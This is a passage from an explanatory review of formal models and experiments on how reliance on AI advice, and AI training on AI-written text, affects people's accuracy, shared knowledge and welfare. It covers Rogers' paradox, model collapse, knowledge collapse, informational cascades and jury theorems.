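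The long-run share of correct agents was 0.578 without the orchestrator and 0.926 with it. Even among correct agents, only 93% survive each step, so 0.926 is close to the highest share possible. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that orchestration resolves Rogers' paradox.

Their settings make this result much less impressive. The orchestrator knows how likely each source is to be right, which is what a person choosing an adviser most needs to know and usually doesn't. Agents also have to take the option it picks. The world changes with probability 0.0001 per step, so about two in three runs of 4,000 steps would contain no change. Copying does well in such a world even without orchestration. When the rate of change in *Model 18* is set to zero, copiers take over almost completely and mean fitness rises well above the learners' level. A fair test would have compared orchestration with unguided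 copying in the same nearly static world. The main text describes such a baseline, but according to the appendix the baseline agents could only learn individually.

Bhatt and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people each answered 60 multiple-choice mathematics questions. Participants without help got 59% right, and those who could hand questions over to a language model or a simulated human adviser got 58%. With suggestions about whom to ask, participants got 61%, and when a mistake also forced them to hand over the next question of that type, they got 65%. Each group had only 20 people and the standard errors were around three or four percentage points, so only the last figure suggests a real improvement. The suggestions relied on accuracy rates measured on questions with known answers, but most questions people bring to an AI have no answer key.

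### How many people must keep learning

In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) extends Collins and colleagues' model to include an AI that trains on text written by earlier AIs. Le solves the extended model exactly.

Le's model contains many independent facts. Between one release of the AI and the next, each fact changes with probability u, and an outdated answer is always wrong. A share h of people find out the facts they need for themselves and are always right, so their payoff is 1 − c, where c is the cost of learning. The rest ask the AI without this cost, so their payoff is the AI's accuracy, a.

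If a is greater than 1 − c, learners do better by asking, and if it is smaller, askers do better by learning. The mix therefore settles where

a = 1 − c.

When learning costs 0.3, the AI ends up 70% accurate. This equation does not include the AI's design or the amount of training data, so a technical improvement would raise accuracy only for a while. More people would then ask the AI instead of investigating, and accuracy would fall back. The equation also implies that the AI is least accurate about whatever is hardest for people to find out, which is where they most need help.

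The share of people who must keep learning depends on where the training text comes from. Let g be the share that an AI wrote directly. People write the rest, and a fraction h of them report what they found out for themselves, so the share of fresh text is f = (1 − g)h. All other text repeats the previous model's answers, which were right with probability a. By the time people use the new model, a fraction u of the facts has changed. The new model's accuracy is therefore

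(1 − u)[f + (1 − f)a].

At equilibrium this must equal a, which is 1 − c. Substituting and solving for f gives

f = u(1 − c) / [c(1 − u)],

and the share of people who must keep learning is h = f/(1 − g). With c = 0.3, u = 0.05 and g = 0, this is 0.035/0.285, or 12.3%. The worked example of Rogers' model had the same share of learners, because asking an AI that repeats its training text in proportion is equivalent to copying a random person.

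The more of the training text AI writes, the more people must keep learning for themselves. If AI writes 30% of the text, 17.5% of people must do so, and if it writes 60%, 31% must. If it writes more than about 88%, the AI would be less than 70% accurate even if everybody learned for themselves, so it would not be worth asking.

Le also simulated 4,000 people and 4,000 facts. Mean payoff rose when the AI became available, because most people were still investigating and the AI was accurate, but then fell back to 0.70 as more people relied on the AI.

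Le varied two assumptions about how an AI learns from text. In one variation, each copied fact has a 5% chance of being lost in training. The share of fresh text needed then rises from 12% to 21%, and it is 10% even in a world that never changes. In the other, the AI gives whichever answer is most common in its training text. It then keeps giving the old answer until the new one has a majority, and the share of fresh text needed rises to 32%. In both variations, the AI's accuracy at equilibrium is still 1 − c.

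This result requires people to notice when the AI has become less useful than learning for themselves. If they overestimated the AI and only 5% kept investigating, its accuracy would fall to about 49% and most people would be worse off than if they had never used it.

### Checking answers, and unequal costs of learning

In an extension of the model, people can check the AI's answer at a cost k and learn for themselves if it is wrong. A checker's payoff is

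1 − k − (1 − a)c,

because everyone who checks pays k and the fraction 1 − a who find an error also pay c. When a = 1 − c, this is higher than the learner's 1 − c if

k < c(1 − c).

With c = 0.3, checking pays if it costs less than 0.21. This is the same threshold as for people who copy one another.

Below it, checkers replace the pure learners, and the population settles where checkers and askers do equally well. Setting a checker's payoff equal to a gives an accuracy of

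a = 1 − k/(1 − c).

If checking lowers a person's payoff by 0.05, accuracy and mean payoff are both 0.929 at equilibrium, compared with 0.70 without checking. About 68% of people check, and the rest accept the AI's answers. Only about 5% of the population has to investigate a given fact from scratch, because the AI is usually right. The equilibrium is stable because if more people check, the AI becomes more accurate, checking becomes less worthwhile, and some people stop checking.

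Because people differ in how hard they find learning, Le also let its cost vary evenly between 0 and 0.6, keeping the average at 0.3. People who find learning easy still learn and are as well off as before, while those who find it hard gain by asking the AI. The AI's accuracy is 1 minus the learning cost of whoever is indifferent between learning and asking, which comes to 0.84 if no training text is AI-written. The strict paradox disappears because some people gain and nobody loses.

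The whole table uses u = 0.05, an average c of 0.3, and g = 0. The shares of people who are correct follow from Le's equations.

| Situation | AI's accuracy | Who investigates or checks | Mean payoff | Share who are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, everybody learns | – | 100% learn | 0.70 | 100% |
| People learn or ask the AI | 0.70 | 12% learn | 0.70 | 74% |
| The same, with unequal learning costs | 0.84 | 27% learn | 0.86 | 88% |
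| People can check for 0.05 | 0.93 | 68% check | 0.93 | 98% |

When learning is harder for some people than for others, the average person is clearly better off than without the AI, but 12% of people are now wrong and almost three-quarters no longer learn anything for themselves. The people who keep learning are those who find it easiest, typically because they already know the subject, and everybody else depends on them. As the share of AI-written text rises from 0 to 0.6, the AI's accuracy falls from 0.84 to 0.76, and people who find learning harder have to start doing it again.

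### Language models trained on earlier models' output

Model collapse is the loss of rare or accurate content in AI models trained on the output of earlier models. Le tested two ways it can happen. Copying can lose information about an unchanging world, much as a small population can lose a difficult skill, or it can preserve information that is no longer true, as in Rogers' model.

To test the first, Le trained a simple statistical model, which predicts each word from the two before it, on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Each model then generated the text used to train the next, for twelve generations. By the end, four out of five of the rarer words had disappeared, and one sample read "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept." When 10% of each generation's text came fresh from the book, the model kept about half of the rarer words, and with 50% it kept 86%.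 It kept all of them when every earlier text remained in the training data. The share of words that survived was within three percentage points of what simple random sampling predicted. A word that appears only once or twice can easily be missing from the next text by chance, and without fresh text it cannot return.

Selecting which output to reuse can make the loss worse. Le trained each generation of OPT-125m, a small language model, only on the half of the previous generation's output that the model itself rated most probable. After ten generations, 5% of the rarer words remained, compared with 57% when the half was chosen at random. This filter resembles copying the majority, since it favours whatever is already common.

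For the second test, Le invented 2,000 people and assigned each to one of 50 cities. Between generations, each person moved with probability u. OPT-125m learned from sentences such as "X lives in Y", some of them freshly written from the current facts and the rest generated by the previous model. Some people appeared hundreds of times in the training text and others about once. In one version of the experiment, each generation started again from the original OPT-125m. In the other, it continued from the previous generation's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. With 30% fresh text, the last five of ten generations gave these results:

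| Chance that a person moves (u) | Restarted: correct | Restarted: outdated | Continued: correct | Continued: outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 2% | 55% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 5% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.4 | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% |

Models trained entirely on fresh text answered correctly about 53% of the time, regardless of how often people moved. The other models became less accurate as people moved more often, and more of their answers named a city where the person used to live. Models that kept their predecessors' weights retained many more facts, including more outdated ones.

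Le measured how well the restarted models retained facts when nobody moved, and used this to predict both their accuracy and their outdated answers when people did move. The average error in predicted accuracy was about two percentage points for people mentioned only a few times, and one point for those mentioned about once. The method failed for the most frequently mentioned people, for whom some predictions were wrong by as much as 70 points, and it poorly described the models that kept their weights.

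New vocabulary did much less harm than changed facts. Le also trained models on research abstracts from a moving window between 2023 and 2026. Replacing all the source text every generation made little difference, because newer abstracts mostly add words and topics without making older abstracts false. Outdated answers should therefore be a greater problem for prices, laws and medical guidelines than for subjects where new work mostly adds to the old.

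OPT-125m has 125 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and is far weaker than current systems. Many current systems can also search the web before answering, which helps if somebody has already published the new fact. The experiments support Le's account of how models lose knowledge when they copy. But nobody has tested whether people switch between asking, checking and learning as the equations assume, or whether an AI's accuracy settles at 1 − c.

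### When other people's AI use makes everyone worse off

In Le's model, the worst equilibrium leaves people as well off as before the AI arrived. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) is more pessimistic. In their model, people work in pairs and share the benefit equally. Each person can do the work, leave it to an AI or do nothing. The AI's work is as good as a person's at first, but it gets worse as more people use the AI, because later versions train on the output of earlier ones.

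In one of their examples, a person's own work takes effort worth 2 and brings 2.25 to each partner. Without AI, everyone works and gets 2.25 + 2.25 − 2 = 2.5. Using the AI takes effort worth only 1.5, so people start to switch, and each of them gains at first. As more people switch, the quality of the AI's work falls. Once half the population uses it, its work brings only 1.75 to each partner. An AI user then saves 0.5 in effort but loses 0.5 from the poorer work, so nobody gains by switching either way. The user's partner also loses 0.5 but saves no effort in return. Since half of all partners use the AI, everyone's average payoff is 2.25, down from 2.5 before the AI existed.

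Baumann and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the work is worth doing even with a partner who does nothing, and the AI's quality falls steeply enough that some people keep working without it. In Le's model, a learner's payoff doesn't depend on what others do, so the population's payoff cannot fall below it at equilibrium. In Baumann and colleagues' model, even people who never use the AI do worse when their partners use it.

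In this model, the AI always makes people better off on tasks they would not otherwise do, such as transcribing recorded conversations. But if getting used to the AI for transcription leads people to use it more for journalism or research, the loss on those tasks grows.

The result depends on how quickly quality declines, which Baumann and colleagues assume rather than measure. In Le's experiment with Darwin's text, keeping all the earlier training data prevented the loss of rarer words. A developer who keeps earlier data may therefore see little decline on subjects that change slowly. Baumann and colleagues also assume that an AI's work is never better than a person's. Where it is better, someone who switches to using the AI may benefit their partner.

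## Economic models of AI advice and shared knowledge

In Rogers' model, and in Le's version with an AI, people go back to learning for themselves once copied answers get bad enough. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe a situation where this correction can fail because one person's learning is of little use unless others have been learning too. As shared knowledge shrinks, people have less reason to learn and may stop altogether. The economists call the end point knowledge collapse, a lasting state in which nobody adds to shared knowledge and none of it remains.

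### Two kinds of knowledge from the same effort

A doctor needs to know how diseases work and what a particular patient's symptoms and history are. Acemoglu and colleagues call the first general knowledge and the second context-specific knowledge. Everyone in a community can use general knowledge, while context-specific knowledge matters to one person making one decision. In the model, context-specific knowledge is also useless without general knowledge. A doctor who can describe the symptoms perfectly but doesn't know what causes them cannot choose a treatment.

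Each person in the model makes two estimates, one about a general question and one about their own case. An estimate counts as correct if it falls within one unit of the truth. The chance of that depends on the precision of the person's information, which is one divided by the variance of its error. If general knowledge has precision X, the chance is

G(X) = 2Φ(√X) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This comes to 68% when X is 1 and 95% when X is 4. If Y is the precision of what people know about their own case, and a decision succeeds only when both estimates are correct, the expected payoff is

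G(X)G(Y) − e^α/α.

Here e is the effort a person puts into learning, and the last term is its cost. The number α, which is always above 1, sets how steeply the cost rises with effort.

The same effort produces both kinds of knowledge. An engineer who tracks down a rare software bug gets a system running again and also discovers something that other engineers could use. How hard the engineer works depends almost entirely on the value of fixing the system, because the discovery mostly benefits strangers. Economists call such an effect on others an externality. In the model, each person is so small a part of the community that their own contribution to general knowledge makes no difference to them, so people learn less than would be best for everyone, even without AI.

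The AI gives each person a recommendation about their own case with precision τ. A person's total precision about their case is then

Y = v + μe + τ,

where v is what they would know without any effort and μ is how much each unit of effort adds. The better the recommendation, the less there is for effort to add, so people make less of it. General knowledge has the opposite effect, because understanding one's own case pays only if one has general knowledge to apply to it. In the basic model the AI adds nothing to general knowledge and does not help people share it.

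### How shared knowledge builds up and wears away

From one generation to the next, shared knowledge changes according to

1/X(next) = 1/(X + λE) + Σ².

X is the precision that the present generation inherits. E is the total effort of everyone who shares knowledge with one another, and λ is the amount of general knowledge that a unit of effort produces, so X + λE is the precision after this generation contributes. The reciprocal of that precision is the uncertainty that remains. The world then changes by a random amount with variance Σ², which adds to the uncertainty the next generation inherits. Σ² plays the same role as the rate of change u in Rogers' model.

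Even if people knew everything about today's world, they would still be uncertain about tomorrow's, so X can never exceed 1/Σ². If they stopped learning, knowledge would fade quickly at first. With Σ² = 0.1, X would fall from 10 to 5 after one generation and to 0.9 after ten.

### When a small stock of knowledge recovers

If shared knowledge falls almost to zero, it will grow back only if people choose to make more effort than is needed to keep it from shrinking further.

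The stock stays constant when X(next) equals X. Solving for effort gives λE = Σ²X²/(1 − Σ²X), which is close to Σ²X² when X is small. Maintaining a small stock therefore takes effort roughly proportional to X².

People increase their effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. The cost of a little more effort is proportional to e^(α−1). Its benefit is proportional to G(X), the chance of being correct about the general question, and for small X this is proportional to √X. Setting e^(α−1) proportional to X^(1/2) gives effort of order

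X^(1/(2(α−1))).

When X is close to zero, raising it to a larger exponent gives a smaller number. Knowledge recovers if the exponent is below 2, because people do more than is needed to maintain it, and disappears if the exponent is above 2, because they do less. The exponent equals 2 when α = 1.25.

When α = 1.5, the exponent is 1. If knowledge falls to a tenth of its level, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a hundredth, but actual effort falls only to a tenth, so the stock of knowledge grows back. When α = 1.2, the exponent is 2.5. The same fall in knowledge then cuts actual effort to about 1/316, which is less than the hundredth needed, so the stock keeps shrinking to zero.

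The condition is easier to judge as an elasticity, the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. In this model the elasticity is 1/(α − 1), and a small stock of knowledge disappears if the elasticity is above 4. At an elasticity of 4, people would cut their effort by about a third if the reward for learning fell by 10%.

### Why the most accurate AI is not the best

When α is below 1.25, a community that starts with plenty of knowledge may still be able to keep it. Each row of the table below shows where one such community settles, according to the model's equations, when α = 1.2, v = 1, μ = 5, λE = 100e and Σ² = 0.1. These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates.

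| Precision of the AI's advice (τ) | Effort per person | Shared knowledge (X) | Correct about the general question | Correct about their own case | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 0.132 | 6.7 | 99% | 80% | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.066 | 5.5 | 98% | 82% | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.026 | 4.0 | 95% | 85% | 0.80 |
| 1.25 | 0.007 | 2.2 | 87% | 87% | 0.75 |
| 1.4 | 0.002 | 1.3 | 75% | 88% | 0.66 |
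| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 89% | 0 |

A moderately accurate AI makes people better off because they save effort and still know more about their own case. The loss of general knowledge outweighs this gain once the AI's precision exceeds about 0.9. The community reaches a tipping point at about 1.47, above which the mean payoff falls from 0.49 to zero in the long run.

More accurate advice also makes the community more fragile before it reaches that point. With an AI of precision 0.9, shared knowledge recovers from any setback that leaves X above about 0.003, but with an AI of precision 1.4, it recovers only if X stays above about 0.17.

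The collapse would be hard to anticipate because payoffs rise at first. The first generation to receive advice of precision 1.5 has a mean payoff of 0.88, higher than any in the table, because it inherits the knowledge that earlier generations worked to acquire. Payoffs then decline, but for about seven generations they stay above the 0.72 that people had without AI.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the best level of AI accuracy is below the maximum on both sides of the dividing line, provided that people start with at least a little knowledge of their own case. With α = 1.5 and the other numbers unchanged, the mean payoff rises from 0.78 without AI to about 0.90 at a precision of 2.3, then falls to 0.78 at a precision of about 4 and 0.41 at 6. A sufficiently accurate AI still destroys most knowledge, but this is not a trap, because knowledge would recover if the AI became less accurate.

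The payoff falls to zero only because advice in the model is worthless to anyone who lacks general knowledge. That assumption seems right for an AI that describes a patient's condition and leaves the doctor to decide on treatment, but wrong for one that names the treatment, since a patient who takes the right tablet may recover without anybody understanding why. However, an AI that names the right treatment must itself contain general medical knowledge, and in the basic model it can acquire that knowledge only from people.

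### Pooling knowledge and blurring advice

When more people share what they learn, the same effort per person adds more to shared knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this always raises the mean payoff of a community that has kept its knowledge and also makes collapse less likely, but the protection grows slowly. In very large communities, the AI precision at which collapse becomes inevitable rises by 2(α − 1) times the natural logarithm of the community's size. With α = 1.2, a community ten times as large could tolerate an AI whose precision is only about 0.92 higher.

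AI may help people pool what they know, for example by summarising scattered reports. In an extension of the model, each extra unit of precision in the AI's advice also multiplies the community's capacity for pooling. Shared knowledge still falls towards zero as the AI improves, unless this multiplier is at least 12 when α = 1.2, or at least 2.7 when α = 1.5.

A single AI trained on everyone's opinions may pool them poorly. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who each start with one noisy observation and then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of the people they listen to. The AI averages everyone's current beliefs and feeds the result back. Because people listen mostly to their own group, the errors of a large group count for too much. An AI that updates quickly also learns from beliefs it has already influenced. If it updates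 too quickly, no range of weightings of its training data reliably makes people more accurate than they would be without AI across the plausible patterns of who listens to whom. Separate AIs for particular communities or topics reliably improve learning, and replacing them with a single global AI makes people less accurate on at least one topic.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar also consider making the AI's advice less accurate on purpose, which a regulator could do by requiring developers to add random error. If the original advice has precision τ and the error has precision κ, the blurred advice has precision 1/(1/τ + 1/κ). In the example with α = 1.2, adding error of precision 2.25 to advice of precision 1.5 lowers the advice's precision to 0.9, the best level. If knowledge has already fallen too far to recover while the advice is available, the regulator first withholds the advice until people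 have rebuilt the stock of knowledge, then allows the blurred version.

The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes this two-phase policy as necessary in general, but according to the paper, a community that still has enough knowledge can skip the first phase. The paper also evaluates policies by their average payoff over an unlimited future, so a ban of any finite length doesn't lower a policy's score, though the people living through it would probably consider it harmful.

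Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, doubt that blurring could work in practice. No developer wants to make its product worse, and a country that leads in AI has little reason to accept a limit on accuracy. They think individual professions might be able to adopt such limits, since several already restrict how their members give advice. They favor strengthening the institutions that collect and check human knowledge, such as universities, professional bodies and open repositories, which one country can do without waiting for others.

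### When the AI itself gets worse

In this model, the AI stays equally accurate, but the knowledge people need to use it disappears. In Baumann and colleagues' model of paired workers, the AI's own work gets worse instead, which lowered the average payoff from 2.50 to 2.25 in the earlier example.

Their formulas give a simple condition for such a loss. Let m be how much value the AI's work loses, counting both partners, as use goes from nobody to everybody. If people did the task before AI existed, its arrival leaves them worse off whenever m is greater than the effort each user saves. In the example, each user saves 0.5. If m is 0.4, everybody ends up using the AI and gains 0.1. If m is 0.8, everybody still uses it but loses 0.3.

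The loss is greatest, at 0.5, when m is 1. When m is higher, some people go back to doing the work themselves, and the average loss equals the share who use the AI multiplied by the effort each user saves. With m = 2, half the population uses it and the loss is 0.25. With m = 4, a quarter does and the loss is about 0.13. An AI that deteriorates slowly can do more harm than one that deteriorates fast, because people keep using it for longer.

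A little AI use would be good for this population. With m = 2, people are better off than before as long as fewer than a quarter of them use the AI, and they do best when one in eight use it. But when each person chooses based on self-interest, half of them use it.

Baumann and colleagues also model people whose habits make them treat two tasks alike, one that they value and one that they would not do without AI. In their example, AI lowers the average payoff by 0.12 when people spend all their time on the valued task, and by 0.75 when they spend 56% of their time on the other task. Above 62%, AI brings a gain of 0.80, but only because people who had to treat both tasks alike would do neither without AI. These large swings come from assuming that the habit is unbreakable. With no habit, the loss shrinks steadily as people spend more time on the task that AI makes worthwhile.

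The problems in the two models need different remedies. Labelling AI-written text so that developers can leave it out of training would help with the decline that Baumann and colleagues describe, but it would not restore people's reasons for learning.

In both models, people who stop learning can start again whenever doing so benefits them. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (Nettasinghe and Zhao, 2026) instead models human skill as changing over time, along with the size and quality of an online archive, the AI's skill and the number of questions people ask it. More skilled people ask the AI fewer questions. If poor AI-written material enters the archive and people learn less from the archive, they ask more questions, which leads to more AI-written material. But people can also learn from good AI answers, so heavy use does not always lower skill. The model also includes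 a gate, such as an encyclopedia's editors, that can keep inaccurate AI text out of the archive.

### How much effort people would withdraw

Kallel and El Louadi's main objection is that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort, on which the tipping point depends. It probably varies widely between occupations. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences, reputations and legal liability to think about, and would not stop learning just because a machine gives good answers. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that professional standards such as minimum years of medical training make effort less elastic.

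A low elasticity removes the trap, but there is still a best level of accuracy, as the example with α = 1.5 shows. A low elasticity raises that level, from a precision of 0.9 to 2.3 in these examples. Kallel and El Louadi go too far when they conclude that with a low elasticity the best AI would be about as accurate as technology allows. That is true only until technology reaches the best level.

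Requiring everyone to learn a minimum amount protects shared knowledge more than a low elasticity does. It adds a fixed quantity of knowledge in every generation, whatever the reward for learning, so the stock cannot fall to zero. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticises the model for leaving out differences between people in a generation and overlap between generations, and argues that including them would change its results about stability. The equation for shared knowledge supports this, because even a small group of people who keep learning or teaching whatever the reward would also prevent the stock from falling to zero.

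To measure the elasticity, Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams or firms that receive AI assistants at different times. Researchers would record how much each person contributes to public knowledge and how many people stop contributing. Activity has fallen on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, but some of the missing discussion may have moved to private channels. Such a study would also capture only the first few years of the response, whereas collapse depends on what people do over generations.

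One test they propose is whether the AI's own advice deteriorates as shared knowledge disappears. They expect that it will, and say the theory would be in doubt if it did not. But this decline comes from their simplified version of the model. In the original, the advice stays accurate, so an AI that remained accurate for decades would not refute it.

### Knowledge that AI produces

Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI can produce general knowledge, and they call the assumption that it adds none the weakest in the model. Their example is AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein shapes are available to all biologists. AI systems have also found faster algorithms and proved theorems.

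Acemoglu and colleagues drop this assumption in an extension. The AI contributes a fixed amount of precision, τ_syn, to general knowledge in each generation:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + λE + τ_syn) + Σ².

Shared knowledge then never falls to zero, because some new knowledge arrives even if nobody makes an effort. More accurate personal advice still reduces both human effort and shared knowledge. The authors think that AI can add such knowledge where something other than an AI can check its output, as in games, the search for algorithms and formal proofs. Elsewhere, AI systems that learn from their own writing may add nothing new.

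Their results for this extension cover effort and shared knowledge but not payoffs, which can change completely. In the community with α = 1.2, human effort added about 13 units of precision in every generation before AI. Suppose that AI adds just 1 unit and people stop learning altogether. Shared knowledge then settles at 2.7, enough to be correct about the general question 90% of the time. With extremely accurate personal advice, the mean payoff approaches 0.90, compared with 0.72 without AI and a maximum of 0.80 when AI contributed no general knowledge. The community no longer needs to limit the AI's accuracy, but since nobody learns for themselves, it would depend entirely on the AI's contributions being sound.

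The example is favourable because this community started with more general knowledge than it needed. But the extension keeps the AI's contribution fixed however accurate its advice becomes. Kallel and El Louadi let the contribution grow with accuracy, which seems more realistic, since a system that gives better advice is often better at research too. In their version, shared knowledge can rise as AI improves. Whether it does may depend on how easily people or machines can check new results in a given field.

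### Where the saved effort goes

The remaining objection is that people might spend the time and effort AI saves on harder problems, and solving those could add more to general knowledge than the work they gave up. Kallel and El Louadi point to workplace studies in which customer-support agents and professional writers became more productive with AI, but acknowledge that those studies measured the workers' own output, not their contribution to other people's knowledge. An AI assistant could also help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, so that less effort produced more shared knowledge.

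Acemoglu and colleagues partly address this in an extension where a person's contribution to general knowledge is proportional to e^β instead of e, where e is effort. In the basic model β is 1, so halving effort halves the contribution. If β is 0.5, halving effort reduces the contribution by only 29%. The condition for a small stock of knowledge to disappear becomes α − 1 < β/4. When α is 1.2, this condition holds if β is above 0.8, but not if β is 0.5. Shared knowledge is therefore safer when reducing effort has less effect on people's contributions.

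This extension still has only one task, so it cannot show what happens when people move their effort to another. The externality gives some reason to doubt that their new work would replace the lost knowledge. People choose new work, as they chose the old, for what it brings them, whether or not it helps others. It would produce as much shared knowledge only by chance, or if somebody rewarded them for producing it. Research grants, academic credit and firms that reward employees for publishing their findings all provide this incentive to some extent.

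## What is lost when many people rely on the same adviser

In the economic models, people who take advice from AI stop adding to shared knowledge, and everyone later suffers from the shortage. Even when knowledge is plentiful and the adviser is excellent, people who all get their answers from one source share its mistakes, so none of them can correct the others.

### Why deferring is reasonable

Nobody can check everything they believe. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) gives examples from his own beliefs, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, and he suspects he lacks the mathematical ability to do so for relativity theory. Instead, he has good reason to believe that somebody else has good reasons. Hardwig argues that this is enough to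 make a belief rational, and that people who insist on judging everything for themselves end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

Researchers depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. None of the authors could have done the experiment alone, and many would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper.

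In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) defends a stronger claim, the pre-emption thesis. If I judge conscientiously that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing an authority than by working the matter out myself, the authority's belief should replace my own reasons, not be added to them. Baril, reviewing Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority*, says that Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so an accurate AI could presumably be one too.

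Some arithmetic shows the appeal of this view. Suppose that an AI answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, that people judging alone are right 70% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's and to one another's. When a person and the AI disagree, the AI is right 89% of the time, so someone who overrules it based on their own opinion will usually be wrong.

*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) objects that replacing all of one's own reasons has problematic results. The example suggests that one of these is losing a warning of error. The AI is wrong 2% of the time when the person agrees with it, and about five times as often when the person disagrees. People who have discarded their own reasons give the same answer as before, but they can no longer notice the disagreement. Baril worries about something else, that working out one's own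 moral and religious beliefs may be part of living well, even if an authority would do it better.

### What a copied opinion is worth as evidence

Hardwig saw a limit to deference. Learning that an expert has evidence for a claim adds nothing to the case for it beyond the evidence itself, and a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has that evidence.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, put this into mathematical form. Suppose that X believes a hypothesis H. The strength of this as evidence is the ratio

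P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).

If Y believes H too, the ratio is multiplied by

P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false).

If Y follows X blindly, Y always agrees with X, whether X is right or wrong, so Y's opinion adds no evidence about whether X is right. The same is true if Y agrees with X only 80% of the time, as long as that rate is the same when X is right as when X is wrong.

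In the example, the AI's answer has a ratio of 0.95/0.05, or 19. For someone who began with no idea, that makes the answer 95% likely to be right. Agreement from one person who judged alone multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.3 and raises the probability to 98%. Agreement from a thousand people who copied the AI's answer leaves it at 95%. Agreement from one person who copies the AI nine times in ten and otherwise judges alone raises it only to 95.2%.

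People can still add evidence after hearing the AI's answer. In Goldman's example, someone listens to X's reasons, looks for objections that X had not considered, and agrees only after answering them. Their agreement adds evidence if they would have been more likely to disagree had X been wrong.

### How sensible choices can mislead everyone who follows

An informational cascade occurs when people sensibly ignore their own evidence because of what others have already chosen. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing one after another between two restaurants. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person has a private hint, all equally reliable, and 99 of the 100 hints favour B. The one person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes there. The second person's hint cancels out the first, which leaves the 51% in favour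 of A, so the second person goes there too. The second person would have chosen A with either hint, so the third person learns nothing from that choice. Everyone ends up in A, although their combined evidence makes it practically certain that B is better.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) analysed a similar model in which both options start out equally likely to be right and undecided people toss a coin. Suppose each person's evidence is 70% accurate and B is right.

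| Person | Own evidence points to | Earlier choices | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | None | A |
| 2 | B | A | A, after a coin toss |
| 3 | B | A, A | A |
| 4 | B | A, A, A | A |

The third person doesn't know about the coin toss. Two choices of A make A about three times as likely as B, and one piece of evidence for B isn't enough to reverse that. The third person would have chosen A with either kind of evidence, so the fourth person and everyone after them are in the same position.

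The formula that Bikhchandani and colleagues derive for the long-run chance of a correct cascade, when each person's evidence has accuracy p, is

p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

With p = 0.7, this is 75%. A person deciding alone would be right 70% of the time, so watching any number of others adds only five percentage points.

Banerjee calls the damage a herd externality, because people who follow the crowd hide their own evidence from everyone after them. He shows that a group might agree in advance to stop the first few people from seeing one another's choices. It also helps if people can see the evidence itself, because in Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, a long enough run of evidence against the popular choice then changes what people do. A cascade is also easy to break because it rests on so little evidence. In the example, one public report that is 70% accurate and favours B would make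 the next person's own evidence matter again.

When people consult an AI that is right 95% of the time, a cascade starts with the first person who asks. The AI's answer outweighs any one person's own evidence, which is right 70% of the time, so even the first person will sensibly adopt the answer when their evidence points the other way. One weak public report would not break this cascade.

### Counting independent judges

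The mathematical reason for wanting independent opinions comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If people choose between two answers, each person has the same probability above one half of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows. When each person is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three, 92% of the time in a group of 11, and almost always in a group of 101. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) describes such theorems as the technical core of arguments that democracy tends to produce correct decisions.

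Shared errors weaken the effect. Averaging n independent judgments divides the variance of their error by n. If every pair of judgments has correlation ρ, the variance falls only as much as it would with

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges. With 1,000 judges and a correlation of 0.5, this effective number is 1,000/500.5, or about two. No group can exceed 1/ρ, so a correlation of only 0.1 limits any crowd to the equivalent of ten judges.

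### When an accurate adviser makes a group less accurate

Suppose now that a large group votes on each question, and that a share d of its members give the AI's answer while the rest judge alone. When the AI is right, the majority is right too. When the AI is wrong, the only correct votes come from the 70% of independent judges who get the answer right, so the majority is correct only if

0.7(1 − d) > 0.5.

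This requires d to be below 1 − 1/(2 × 0.7), or about 29%.

| Share who defer | Average person is correct | Correct votes when the AI is wrong | Majority is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 70% | Nearly 100% |
| 20% | 75% | 56% | Nearly 100% |
| 40% | 80% | 42% | 95% |
| 100% | 95% | 0% | 95% |

Each person who starts to defer becomes more accurate, but the group becomes less accurate once more than 29% of its members defer. Self-interest doesn't correct this, because when 40% defer, a person who went back to judging alone would be right 70% of the time instead of 95%, and the majority's answer would stay the same unless more than a tenth of the group did the same.

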